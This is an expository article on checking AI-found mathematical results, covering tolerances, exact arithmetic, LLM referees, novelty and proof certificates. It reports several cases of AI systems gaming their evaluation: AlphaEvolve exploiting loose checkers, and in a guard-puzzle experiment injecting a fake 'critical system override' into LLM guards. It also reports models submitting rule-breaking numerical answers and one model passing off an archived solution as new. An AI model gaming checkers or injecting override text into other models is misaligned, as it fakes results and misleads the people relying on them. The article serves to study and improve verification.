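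The safest remedy is to score each candidate by the worst case. The moving sofa problem asks for the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. A checker that tests only snapshots of the movement may pass a sofa that cuts through a wall between snapshots. For a three-dimensional version, Georgiev and colleagues counted only the small cells of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor the whole time. This guarantees a volume of at least 1.81, slightly below their best estimate of 1.84 but above the estimates of 1.74 and 1.77 for the two earlier candidates.

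Programs that are supposed to work for every size raise the same issue. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad is to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an n-by-n grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. Georgiev and colleagues scored AlphaEvolve's programs only on values of n that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best arrangement for those sizes, but one of the successful programs performed inconsistently on other sizes.

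A surprising result can also come from the researchers' own mistake rather than a loophole. In another experiment, the team asked AlphaEvolve to confirm which pairs of constants make an inequality about polynomials true. It couldn't rule out some pairs the team had expected to fail. They had overlooked the condition that the polynomial's roots must sum to zero. One of their extreme cases needed an odd number of real roots, all the same distance from zero, and such roots can't sum to zero unless they are all zero.

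### Rounding and tolerances

The largest circle that fits in a square with sides of length 1 has a radius of 0.5. Computer arithmetic usually rounds, so a checker might reject this circle because of a tiny error. Programmers therefore often add a *tolerance*, a small margin of error that the checker ignores. With a tolerance of 0.001, a circle of radius 0.501 passes and appears to beat the maximum, even though it sticks out of the square on all four sides. Reducing its radius by 0.001 makes it valid but removes the apparent improvement.

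A popular test problem is to pack 26 circles of any sizes into the same square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that different systems check the packing with different tolerances. OpenEvolve's checker allows violations of up to a millionth, while AlphaEvolve's allows no overlap. This could matter because the scores are close. ShinkaEvolve, another open-source system, reached 2.635983283 with a tolerant checker, about 0.00012 more than AlphaEvolve's 2.63586276.

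A short calculation shows that the lead is real. If no violation is larger than a millionth, cutting every radius by a millionth removes them all. For 26 circles, this lowers the sum of the radii by 0.000026, much less than the lead. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports that a cut of a hundred-millionth per circle was enough, and that the system also reached 2.635977 under AlphaEvolve's stricter checker. A tolerance of a millionth would be too loose for smaller improvements. EinsteinArena's gain for 21 circles in a rectangle was in the seventh decimal place, and a checker with that tolerance could accept an invalid packing as a gain of that size.

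A checker can avoid rounding errors by repeating the final test in exact arithmetic, because the numbers in ordinary computer arithmetic are fractions. Suppose two circles have centers at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and radii of 0.7071. The distance between the centers is √2, whose decimals never end, so the checker compares squares instead. The radii add up to 1.4142, whose square is 1.99996164. This is less than 2, so the circles don't overlap.

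Interval arithmetic uses guaranteed limits. For example, √2 lies between 1.4142 and 1.4143, so two circles with centers √2 apart certainly don't overlap if their radii add up to 1.4142 or less, and certainly do if the sum is 1.4143 or more. If the sum is in between, the check needs tighter limits on √2.

Both methods are slower than ordinary arithmetic. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues tried a fast checker that rounds and a slower, more reliable one that uses fractions. A search can use the fast checker for most candidates, as long as every announced result has passed the slow one.

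Sometimes ordinary computer arithmetic isn't precise enough even to rank the candidates. In April 2026, EinsteinArena's agents were reducing the overlaps between spheres in eleven dimensions, and the overlaps became too small for standard arithmetic. Together AI, the company behind the site, had to improve the checker overnight.

Rounding can also produce a wrong whole number. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) describes a system that searches for control methods and proves limits on how many steps they need. In one test case, rounded logarithms gave a limit of 10,000 steps, but exact arithmetic gives 10,001. None of the published limits turned out to be wrong, and the system now recalculates every one exactly.

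The same system had a more serious flaw in its use of Lean. The original audit read a log to find out which assumptions a proof relied on, but the proof file could print false entries in that log. As a result, the audit accepted a proof of a false statement. AI agents instructed to attack the system exposed the flaw. A separate program now looks up the assumptions directly, and a routine test plants a fake assumption to check that the program rejects it. People can test any checker this way, by giving it objects they know are bad.

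A second checker also helps, especially if someone else writes it from the definition of the problem instead of copying code from the first. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports ten new records for packing between 101 and 114 circles into a square. Sander's system tested each candidate with a checker separate from the program that produced it. Packomania, a website that keeps such records, then independently accepted the results.

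### Twenty matching digits

Some problems require an exact formula for a number that computers can already calculate to many digits. HorizonMath, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, includes many of these. One is to find a formula for an integral from physics with a value of about 1.77425. A program that estimates the integral to a hundred digits will match the reference value without supplying a formula. The rules therefore forbid numerical integration, truncated infinite sums, and decimal approximations typed into the code.

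Many answers matched the reference value but broke these rules, according to the benchmark's rule checker:

| Matching answers that broke the rules | System |
|---|---|
| 50 | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, extra-high setting |
| 43 | GPT-5.4 Pro |
| 16 | GPT-5.6 Sol Max |
| 13 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 10 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 5 | GLM 5.1 |
| 4 | Kimi K2.6 |

The table doesn't reliably show which models are most inclined to break rules, because the GPT models also attempted more problems. But a benchmark that checked only the digits would have accepted all of these answers.

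Even when an answer follows the rules, the checker compares at most 20 digits. A match is strong evidence for a short formula. If someone tried a million short formulas unrelated to the reference value, the chance that any of them would match it to 20 digits is roughly one in 100 trillion, but about ten would match it to five digits. A match is much weaker evidence for a long formula, because a fraction with enough digits can match any number to 20 digits. Wang and colleagues show the models no more than five digits in the question, which makes it harder to fit a formula to the answer, although a model that can run code may be able to calculate more.

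The estimate also assumes that a match could only be an accident, but two different numbers can be close for a mathematical reason. The number e raised to the power π√163 is

262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925...

The number e^(π√163) is not a whole number, but it differs from 262537412640768744 by less than a trillionth, and number theory explains why they are so close. A checker that compares the two numbers rounded to 20 digits would accept them as equal.

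For the integral, GPT-5.4 Pro proposed this formula:

Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The two terms are about 0.92704 and 0.84721, which add up to 1.77425. Wang and colleagues found that the formula matches the integral to 140 digits. That isn't a proof, but they also give a derivation, and a reader who has checked it no longer has to rely on the matching digits. Several changes of variable turn the integral into the second derivative of a function with a known formula, and evaluating that derivative at 1 gives exactly the proposed answer.

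### A language model as referee

A language model applies HorizonMath's rules, so people still have to trust its judgment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may accept answers with subtle loopholes or reject unusual but legitimate ones.

An experiment by Georgiev and colleagues shows how a search can exploit a language model inside a scoring program. They invented a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors, which hide $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only about the prize behind Door A. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and AlphaEvolve wrote the questions.

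Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should have won $110 every time. It won only $83 on average, because the models playing the guards mishandled questions about what they would say if asked something else. Simpler wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then began to manipulate the guards. A message claiming that a system error required them to answer truthfully won $103, and a fake "critical system override" won the full $110, but the final questions no longer solved the puzzle under its own rules.

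The models had much less opportunity to exploit HorizonMath's referee, because they generally had one attempt at each problem and couldn't adjust their answers in response to its decisions. A system that searched or trained against the referee for thousands of rounds might learn to produce answers that the referee wrongly accepts. An ordinary program could do part of the referee's job by accepting only formulas built from a fixed list of operations. But it would also need a rule for telling a natural fraction from one that merely encodes a decimal approximation, and any limit on length would be somewhat arbitrary.

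### Is the object new?

A checker identifies records by comparing a result's score with the number someone entered as the previous best. If that person missed a better result in the literature, the checker can wrongly report a record.

One of AlphaEvolve's first announced improvements was a valid bound, but it improved only on one older approach. It concerned an uncertainty principle, which limits how early a function and its Fourier transform (the function described as a combination of waves) can both stop being negative. AlphaEvolve lowered an upper bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Georgiev and colleagues later noted that earlier work had already reached 0.32831 and that unpublished work had reached 0.3102.

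Telling whether a construction is new can be just as difficult. A *Kakeya set* in a finite grid contains a line in every direction, and the goal is to make it as small as possible. AlphaEvolve found a good construction in four dimensions, which Georgiev and colleagues at first thought was a larger advance than it was. They later found that it matched a construction from a published paper everywhere except in a three-dimensional part of the space. They hadn't given AlphaEvolve that paper. The language model may have learned the idea from its training data or rediscovered it, and checking the set can't show which.

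In a more clear-cut case, described in *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, the model found an archived solution from an earlier run and returned it as its own proposal. A program can catch an exact copy like this by comparing files, but it may miss a copy with small changes.

A checker can also pass many candidates that improve nothing. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) describes a ShinkaEvolve run intended to improve a bound on a constant from complex analysis. Of the 103 programs tested, 88 passed, but all 88 were the original program with cosmetic changes and gave the same bound.

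### Was it hard to find?

People may assume that a record took great ingenuity, especially if it replaces one that stood for years. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, tested this on three of AlphaEvolve's geometry problems with two existing optimization programs, FICO Xpress and SCIP. These *solvers* use no language model. The user writes down the unknowns, the goal and the conditions, and the solver searches for the best solution. For circles, the unknowns are the centers and radii, and the main condition is that no two circles overlap:

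(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)²

Another of the problems is to spread points out evenly, by making the largest distance between any two points as small as possible compared with the smallest. For the corners of a square, the largest distance is √2 times the smallest, so the squared ratio is 2. The third problem is to pack hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible hexagon. Without any changes to the solvers, Berthold and colleagues improved on AlphaEvolve in each of these cases:

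| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | Solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 points in the plane, squared ratio | Lower | 12.88927 | 12.88924 |
| 14 points in space, squared ratio | Lower | 4.16585 | 4.16578 |
| 32 circles in a square, sum of radii | Higher | 2.93794 | 2.93957 |
| 11 hexagons, side of outer hexagon | Lower | 3.93010 | 3.92485 |
| 12 hexagons, side of outer hexagon | Lower | 3.94192 | 3.94165 |

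AlphaEvolve's hexagon packings were valid records, but they weren't optimal. Existing solvers could beat them, often within minutes.

Two of the five researchers work for FICO, which sells Xpress, and the other three helped develop SCIP. These ties are a reason for caution about the choice of problems, but not about the solutions, which the researchers checked with AlphaEvolve's own code and which anyone can check again. All three problems are easy to write as equations and inequalities, so the results are weak evidence of how solvers would do on the rest of the 67.

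Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, asked whether the evolutionary search is needed. They tested two alternatives. The simpler one samples many separate programs from a language model and keeps the best. The other works in rounds, showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of score. They ran both methods and ShinkaEvolve on nine AlphaEvolve problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method.

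The method with rounds matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems and AlphaEvolve's published results on four, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so some of the differences may be luck. For the 16 points, both simple methods reached 12.88923, practically the same as the solvers' result. But for the kissing problem in eleven dimensions, they found only 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve 402, far fewer than AlphaEvolve's 593. The 593 spheres were therefore much harder for these methods to find than the 16 points, but checking the two objects would not reveal this.

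How people set up a problem often mattered more than the search method. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the uncertainty problem to allow a larger class of functions, all three methods improved the bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482. This gain is about twenty times AlphaEvolve's, but 0.3482 is still worse than the 0.32831 in the literature.

Hints in the prompt also affected the scores. With ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for packing 26 circles, which contains expert advice, all three runs reached its best published score. With a minimal prompt, only one of three did. The prompt in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) also contains hints, giving the score to beat and suggesting refining the circles' positions with SciPy, a standard library of numerical methods. Berthold and colleagues point out that OpenEvolve's final program for this problem also calls a SciPy optimizer. So an existing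 algorithm did part of the work that people might credit to the language model.

Combining language models with older methods may work better than either alone. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) has a language model write programs for basin-hopping, an older method that repeatedly disturbs a solution and improves it again. With light human adjustments, its results match or exceed the solvers'. Older methods have not always caught up with AlphaEvolve, either. The mathematician Damek Davis tried many of them on one of AlphaEvolve's problems about functions and could not improve on its result.

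Georgiev and colleagues see the main gain as speed across many fields, not results beyond the reach of experts. In a problem about routing traffic around a ring-shaped network, they raised a lower bound from 1.1 to 1.119. The researcher behind the earlier bound had searched hundreds of millions of cases, which he called "a cumbersome undertaking for both the author and his computer". Georgiev and colleagues estimate that their own effort took hours instead of weeks.

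This is a good reply to the solver comparison, because a solver also needs someone to put the problem in a suitable form. Berthold and colleagues answer that this is often easy, and that changing a problem may mean editing only a line or two. They see the two technologies as complementary and suggest that language models could help write the descriptions that solvers need. Saving labor is still a different achievement from finding something that experts couldn't. Saving labor also depends on having a reliable checker, and AlphaEvolve's use of loopholes in checkers shows that writing one can take considerable care.

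Cheap records may also reflect a problem's neglect more than the AI's ability. Sander's ten records cost $27.72 in language model fees and took at most 15 rounds of improvement, yet they beat the old ones by 2.4% to 5.4%. Gains that large at that price suggest that few people had tried hard to improve the old packings.

### Does it matter?

A record packing of 101 circles and the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture can both pass their checks, but mathematicians care far more about the second because of what the conjecture meant to their field. A checker doesn't measure that significance. *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI, which Epoch AI sorts into levels of significance using the opinions of mathematicians, especially those on Epoch AI's editorial board.

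## How can a finite object settle an infinite or continuous question?

A checker can test only finitely many numbers, but many mathematical questions are about infinitely many functions, graphs or primes. FunSearch's cap set bound relies on a theorem that turns a list of words into cap sets in arbitrarily high dimensions. Other questions need different theorems to reduce them to a finite check, with proofs that range from a paragraph to a long paper.

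### Step functions and loaded dice

Suppose someone picks two numbers between −1/4 and 1/4 at random, independently and by the same rule, and adds them. The rule may favor some numbers over others. The sum lies between −1/2 and 1/2, an interval of length 1, so if it were spread evenly, its probability density would be 1 everywhere. No rule achieves this, and the question is how close a rule can come.

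A function f describes the rule, and its *autoconvolution* describes the sum:

(f \* f)(t) = ∫ f(x) f(t − x) dx

The *autocorrelation constant* C is the largest number such that, for every function f that is never negative and is zero outside the interval, the peak of f \* f is at least C times the squared area under f. The constant matters in the study of Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairs all have different sums. Any single such function gives an upper bound on C.

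To get a bound that a program can check exactly, divide the interval into n equal steps and let f have a constant height on each, a₁ to aₙ. Each step has width 1/(2n), so the area under f is the sum of the heights divided by 2n. Let a \* a be the list whose entries add up the products aᵢaⱼ with the same value of i + j. When t is a multiple of the step width, f \* f equals an entry of this list divided by 2n, or zero at the two ends. Between these points its graph is a straight line, because the overlap between any two steps grows or shrinks at a constant rate. The peak is therefore at one of the points, and no higher value can hide between them. Dividing the peak by the squared area gives

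C ≤ 2n × (largest entry of a \* a) / (a₁ + ... + aₙ)²

This paragraph is the whole reduction theorem. It also turns the problem into one about dice. Load two n-sided dice so that the chance of each face is proportional to its height, and the bound is 2n times the probability of the likeliest total. For a fair six-sided die, the likeliest total is 7, with probability 1/6, so the bound is 12/6 = 2. Uneven heights do better:

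| Heights | a \* a | Sum of heights | Upper bound on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1/2 | 1, 1, 1/4 | 3/2 | 16/9 ≈ 1.778 |
| 1, 1/2, 3/8 | 1, 1, 1, 3/8, 9/64 | 15/8 | 128/75 ≈ 1.707 |

Each new height brings one more entry of a \* a up to exactly 1. Continuing the pattern lowers the bound towards π/2, about 1.5708. A computer search can find a function with only ten steps that gives a bound below π/2, which disproves the conjecture that π/2 was the best possible.

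Before AlphaEvolve, the best upper bound was 1.50992. Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve about the method behind that record, which picks a promising direction for changing the heights and then moves the best distance along it. AlphaEvolve developed search programs that lowered the bound to 1.5032, using a function that *ThetaEvolve* describes as having 600 equal steps. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) reached 1.50286 with 30,000 steps. The lowest bound published by October 2026 appears to be 1.502745, from *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Their system used an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which kept notes on which ideas had worked and received no further training.

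Checking a function with 30,000 steps takes about 450 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. Rounding errors are easy to avoid because any nonnegative heights give a valid bound. The checker can multiply the heights by a large number, round them to whole numbers, and do every later calculation exactly on the resulting function.

Sometimes the easiest object to check is a distribution rather than a function. *An improved lower bound for the minimum-autocorrelation constant* (2026) concerns how large the smallest value of a similar quantity can be. Its exact certificate is for a distribution that puts some of its weight on a single point, which no ordinary function can do. A separate argument replaces the distribution with an ordinary function while keeping the bound. A reader has to check this argument too, and can easily overlook it after the exact calculation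 has passed.

### Gadgets

Some theorems establish that a problem is hard even to solve approximately. These are claims about every possible program, but part of the proof can be a small graph, called a *gadget*, that a checker can test.

Suppose a teacher has a list of trios of students and wants to divide the class into two teams that split as many of the trios as possible. We can represent this as a graph with a vertex for each student and an edge between every two members of each trio. A pair that belongs to more than one trio gets one edge for each. If a trio is split, two of its three edges run between the teams, and otherwise none do. The number of edges between the teams is therefore always twice the number of split trios.

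The triangle is a gadget that translates the trio problem into MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many joins as possible between them. Suppose it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to tell lists in which every trio can be split from lists in which at most 95% can. For a list of 100 trios, the best cut has 200 joins in the first case and at most 190 in the second. A fast program that always found a cut with more than 95% of the maximum number of joins could tell the two cases apart, so no such program exists unless P = NP.

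Checking the triangle means checking all eight ways to put three students on two teams. The reduction theorem extends the result to lists of every length.

In an earlier paper, *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures: Hardness of Approximation* (2025), Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta used AlphaEvolve to find more complicated gadgets. Among other results, they proved that for MAX-4-CUT, where the vertices go into four groups instead of two, it is NP-hard to guarantee more than about 98.7% of the best possible value. The previous figure was 98.83%, and a lower figure is a stronger result because it rules out more programs.

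The gadget for MAX-4-CUT has 19 vertices, joined by edges of different weights. Some of the vertices belong only to the gadget, and the checker has to find the best placement of these for every arrangement of the others. Each vertex can go in any of four groups, so there are 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, arrangements of all 19. A careful program can use symmetry to skip many of these, but a search has to score a large number of candidates, and checking each one exhaustively would be far too slow.

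The researchers therefore had AlphaEvolve improve the checker as well, which made it up to 10,000 times faster. A search that can change its own checker might introduce a mistake that speeds up checking and raises scores. The researchers used the fast checker during the search but checked the final gadgets with the original brute-force program, so a bug in the fast checker could have wasted time or made the search miss a good gadget, but it couldn't have made a false theorem look true.

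A reader still has to trust the brute-force program, the reduction theorem and the earlier theorem about the hard problem that the reduction starts from, none of which AlphaEvolve supplied. Nagda and colleagues say in their later paper on Ramsey numbers that designing proof structures to suit AlphaEvolve took significant human effort in the gadget work.

### A formula for infinitely many primes

Testing a program on many sizes doesn't prove that it works for all of them. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it is 41².

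Georgiev and colleagues faced this question with Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. They worked on grids whose coordinates are integers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime and arithmetic is modulo p. They ran AlphaEvolve in generalizer mode and scored each program on many large primes.

In three dimensions, one of its constructions proves that the smallest Kakeya set has at most

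p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points whenever p leaves remainder 1 after division by 4. For p = 13, this is 697 of the grid's 2,197 points. The improvement is slight. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms, plus an unspecified amount that could grow in proportion to p.

Two more AI systems from Google DeepMind helped with the proof. Deep Think, which writes arguments in ordinary mathematical language, received AlphaEvolve's program and derived the formula and a proof. The team found that the formula matched the actual sizes for several primes, which gave them some confidence in the proof but did not establish that it was correct. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, then turned the argument into a formal proof.

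If someone had already proved that the size was a cubic polynomial in p, comparing sizes at four primes would have settled the size for every prime, because four values determine a cubic. That still wouldn't have shown that the sets contain a line in every direction for every prime, which needs a separate argument.

In four dimensions, even the formula was harder to check. Deep Think's proof connected the size of the set to elliptic curves, a type of cubic equation whose number of solutions modulo p varies irregularly from prime to prime. The proof gave an estimate with an error term, so the team couldn't compare it directly with the computed sizes as they had in three dimensions. The proof was also too difficult for AlphaProof, so they checked it by hand, as they did in five dimensions.

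The pipeline therefore ran without a human proof-reader only where the proof was fairly elementary and Lean's library already contained everything the proof needed. The three-dimensional proofs were elementary but long. They involved counting points without counting any twice, which is tedious for people but well suited to a proof checker.

In work on *Nikodym sets*, by contrast, AlphaEvolve's construction gave people a useful idea, but its own properties didn't settle the question. A set is Nikodym if every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve's first construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that were hard for Deep Think to analyze. People found a better construction by using simpler surfaces and adding an argument based on random choices. Terence Tao wrote up the proof in a separate paper.

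### A true solution near an approximate one

Equations about fluids, heat or orbits rarely have solutions that anyone can write down. A computer can find functions that almost satisfy them, and sometimes a theorem guarantees that an exact solution lies nearby.

The equation x² − 2 = 0 shows how this works. At x = 1.4, the left side is −0.04. To the right of 1.4, the slope of x² − 2 is at least 2.8, so the function must reach zero within 0.04/2.8, or about 0.0143, of 1.4. This proves, without calculating √2, that an exact solution lies between 1.4 and 1.4143.

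A small error does not by itself prove that a solution exists. At x = 0, x² + 0.0001 is 0.0001, which is 400 times closer to zero than the value in the first example, but x² + 0.0001 = 0 has no real solution. The argument fails because the slope at x = 0 is zero, so a small change in x barely changes the value.

For a fluid, the unknown is a function instead of a number. Putting the approximate solution into the equations leaves a *residual*, which a computer can bound everywhere with interval arithmetic. The proof replaces the slope with an estimate of how strongly the equations resist small changes to the solution. This estimate must cover infinitely many possible changes, so a person usually proves most of it and leaves a finite number of inequalities to the computer.

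Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou used such an argument in 2022 for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. They proved that a fluid in a cylinder can start out moving smoothly and develop, in a finite time, a *singularity*, a point where its rate of rotation becomes infinite. Simulations by Guo Luo and Hou had suggested this almost a decade earlier, but a simulation can't follow a quantity to infinity.

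Chen and Hou instead rescaled space and time so that the fluid near the singularity seemed to settle into a nearly fixed shape. They computed an approximation to this shape, bounded its residual and proved that any flow starting close enough to it stays close. Such a flow develops a singularity in the original coordinates. The proof combines long hand estimates with interval calculations by computer, so rerunning the code checks only part of it. AI did not supply the approximate solution or the theorem.

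*Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025), by a team of mathematicians and Google DeepMind researchers, used neural networks to look for unstable singularities, which are harder to find because a tiny disturbance is enough to keep a flow from reaching them. An ordinary simulation is therefore unlikely to run into one. The team trained the networks, which were not language models, to represent the shape of the flow directly and make its residual as small as possible. For some equations, the residual was almost as small as the computer's rounding errors allowed.

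These were numerical candidates, while Chen and Hou's result was a finished proof. The small residuals made the candidates good starting points for proofs, but they could still have been like x = 0 in the second example, with no exact solution nearby. A proof would have to bound the residuals rigorously and show that an exact solution exists near the candidate. For an unstable singularity, it would also have to control the directions in which small disturbances grow.

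Rigorous numerical work can be extremely accurate when the problem has the right structure. *The first 128 digits of an autoconvolution inequality* (Rechnitzer, 2026) considers the problem of minimizing the total of the squared values of f \* f, rather than its peak, and proves upper and lower bounds close enough to fix the first 128 digits of the minimum. The bounds for the peak problem are much further apart. The upper bound on C is about 1.5027, and the best lower bound reported in 2026 is 1.2937. One reason for the difference is that the problem with squares is convex, so a function that can't be improved by small changes is the best overall, which isn't guaranteed in the peak problem.

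### When AI supplies the theorem

People supplied the reduction theorems for step functions, for gadgets, and for Chen and Hou's singularity. Deep Think wrote the proofs for the Kakeya sets in 2025, although people had to check the proofs in four and five dimensions. AI systems have since taken on more of this work.

*AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (Kim and Pilanci, 2026) raised the lower bound on C from 1.28 to 1.2937. A lower bound has to hold for every function, so the method replaces the original problem with an easier one whose minimum can't be higher than the true value. The easier problem allows candidates that the original doesn't, and adding conditions that every function in the original problem satisfies can bring the minimum closer to the true value.

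Two agents running Claude Opus 4.6 looked for these conditions. One proposed a condition with a proof, added it to the program and calculated the new bound. The other checked the proof and searched for a function that violated the condition. This check is essential because a condition that wrongly excludes even one function can produce a bound that is too high, and careful arithmetic would not reveal the mistake. A person then reviewed the arguments and removed conditions that weren't needed. Interval arithmetic guarantees the final number for the easier problem, but Kim and Pilanci did not formalize the argument connecting that problem to the original one, and they say that the correctness of this step rests on human judgment.

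AI has also solved one of these problems completely. It asks how close f \* f can come to being a flat-topped block with vertical sides. The score is the total of its squared values, divided by the product of its total and its peak. A perfect block would score 1, and a theorem rules out anything higher. A single step gives a triangle, which scores 2/3. Crmarić, Kovač and Rupčić (2026), in *Sharpness of the Martin-O'Bryant autoconvolution inequality*, list how the record for step functions rose:

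| Date | Steps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| September 2009 | 20 | 0.88923 |
| May 2025 (AlphaEvolve) | 50 | 0.89620 |
| June 2025 | 575 | 0.90156 |
| August 2025 | 2,399 | 0.94136 |
| November 2025 (AlphaEvolve) | 50,000 | 0.96100 |

By November 14, 2026, the record on EinsteinArena had reached 0.96366, but it was still unknown whether scores would level off below 1. Crmarić and colleagues then proved that step functions can score as close to 1 as desired. This settled the constant, so further records cannot change it.

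ChatGPT found the proof in conversations between June and November 2026. The mathematicians describe the conversations as essentially autonomous, although the model had access to their files, including sketches of a construction for a similar problem. The mathematicians simplified the proof and wrote the paper, and ChatGPT produced a formal proof in Lean.

The construction uses the same numbers as the simple step functions above. Multiplying 1, 1/2 and 3/8 together in different ways gives these three lists:

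- (1)
- (1/2, 1/2)
- (3/8, 1/4, 3/8)

Combining the second list with itself, in the same way as a \* a, gives (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). Adding twice the third list gives (1, 1, 1), which is flat. Longer lists of the same kind give longer flat stretches. ChatGPT's function contains many scaled copies of these lists, placed far enough apart that their flat stretches don't interfere. Most of f \* f then consists of long plateaus of nearly equal height.

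No search of the earlier kind could have settled this, because a finite step function never scores exactly 1. Such a search could not have produced even much weaker results. The paper gives an explicit function guaranteed to score above 0.99, but it has more than 10 to the power 10²⁶ steps. No computer could store its list of heights, so the only way to verify its score is to check the theorem.

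## Can the opposite bound, or non-existence, be checked the same way?

A single graph can prove a lower bound on a Ramsey number but not an upper bound. Nagda and colleagues say upper bounds need a fundamentally different approach. For some problems, though, a short certificate proves that no better solution exists, and a program can check it as easily as it checks a witness.

Suppose five points form a ring and we want to choose as many as possible without choosing two neighbors. Choosing two is easy. To prove that nobody can choose three, let x₁ be 1 if we choose the first point and 0 if we don't, and so on. The rules are:

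x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1, x₃ + x₄ ≤ 1, x₄ + x₅ ≤ 1, x₅ + x₁ ≤ 1

Each point appears in two of these conditions, so adding all five shows that twice the number of chosen points is at most 5. The number of chosen points is therefore at most 2.5, and since it is a whole number, it is at most 2, which proves the bound without checking each of the ten groups of three points.

### Adding up conditions

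The same method works for any *linear program*, a problem of maximizing a weighted sum under conditions that limit other weighted sums. The certificate is a list of multipliers, one for each condition. A checker multiplies each condition by its multiplier and adds the results to get the bound. If the unknowns can be fractions, the *duality* theorem guarantees that the best multipliers give the exact maximum.

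Problems about choosing objects need whole-number solutions, and for these the certificate may not prove the best possible bound. Suppose all five points are neighbors of one another, so that we can choose only one. Setting every x to 1/2 still satisfies all ten conditions and gives a total of 2.5, so adding these conditions together can't prove a bound lower than 2, even after rounding down. To prove the bound of 1, someone first has to find a stronger condition.

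An argument of this kind completes one of the AI results on Zarankiewicz numbers, the 11-by-22 table with 121 ones. Bhan and colleagues quote an upper bound that Steven Roman proved with a linear program, and the proof for this case is short.

Any three rows can all have a 1 in at most two columns, because a third column would complete the forbidden pattern, three rows and three columns with a 1 at every crossing. There are 165 groups of three rows, so the columns contain at most 330 groups of three 1s in total. The number of such groups in a column with c ones is at least 10c − 40:

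| Ones in the column | Groups of three | 10c − 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −10 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 20 | 20 |
| 7 | 35 | 30 |

If the table has T ones, adding this up over 22 columns gives 10T − 880 ≤ 330, so T is at most 121. The same calculation gives 132 for the 12-by-22 table, which is also the exact value. For the 11-by-21 table it gives 117, one more than the exact value of 116, so proving that value depends on a stronger bound from later work.

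### Certificates made of squares

Other certificates use the fact that a square is never negative. At x = 1, the polynomial x⁴ − 4x equals −3. This identity proves that it never goes lower:

x⁴ − 4x + 3 = (x² − 1)² + 2(x − 1)²

A reader only has to multiply out the right-hand side to confirm that the conclusion holds for every x, which testing selected points could not establish. *Semidefinite programming*, an extension of linear programming, lets a computer search for such sums of squares. The search can fail even when the claim is true, because some polynomials are never negative but aren't sums of squares.

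Squares also give upper bounds on kissing numbers. If we draw an arrow of length 1 from the center of the middle sphere towards the center of each sphere touching it, any two arrows are at least 60 degrees apart, so their inner product is at most 1/2.

An easier problem shows the idea. Suppose m arrows of length 1 all have inner products of at most −1/3 with one another. The squared length of their sum is m, from each arrow paired with itself, plus the m(m − 1) inner products of different arrows, so it is at most m − m(m − 1)/3. A squared length can't be negative, so m is at most 4. The arrows from the center of a regular tetrahedron to its corners reach this bound.

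For kissing numbers, the certificate is a polynomial f(t) that is never positive when t is between −1 and 1/2, and that is a sum of standard polynomials, called Gegenbauer polynomials, with no negative coefficients. *New upper bounds for average kissing numbers* (Bockhaus and Glazyrin, 2026) gives the short proof, which goes back to Philippe Delsarte's work in the 1970s. The sum of f over all pairs of the m arrows, including each arrow with itself, is at most m × f(1), because pairs of different arrows add nothing positive. The condition on the coefficients makes the same sum at least m² × f₀, where f₀ is the average of f over all directions. So m is at most f(1)/f₀.

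In eight dimensions, this polynomial works:

f(t) = (t + 1)(t + 1/2)² t² (t − 1/2)

Between −1 and 1/2, only the last factor can be negative, so f is never positive there. All seven coefficients are positive, f(1) is 9/4, and f₀ is 3/320. Dividing f(1) by f₀ gives exactly 240, the number of spheres in the best known arrangement. Andrew Odlyzko and Neil Sloane, and independently Vladimir Levenshtein, used this method in 1979 to settle dimensions 8 and 24.

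### One function against every packing

Sphere packing asks what fraction of space equal spheres can fill. Cohn and Elkies (2003), in *New upper bounds on sphere packings I*, adapted Delsarte's method to this problem. If the spheres have diameter 1, the certificate is a function f that is never positive at distance 1 or more from the origin and whose Fourier transform is never negative. The density is then at most

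(volume of one sphere) × f(0) / (integral of f)

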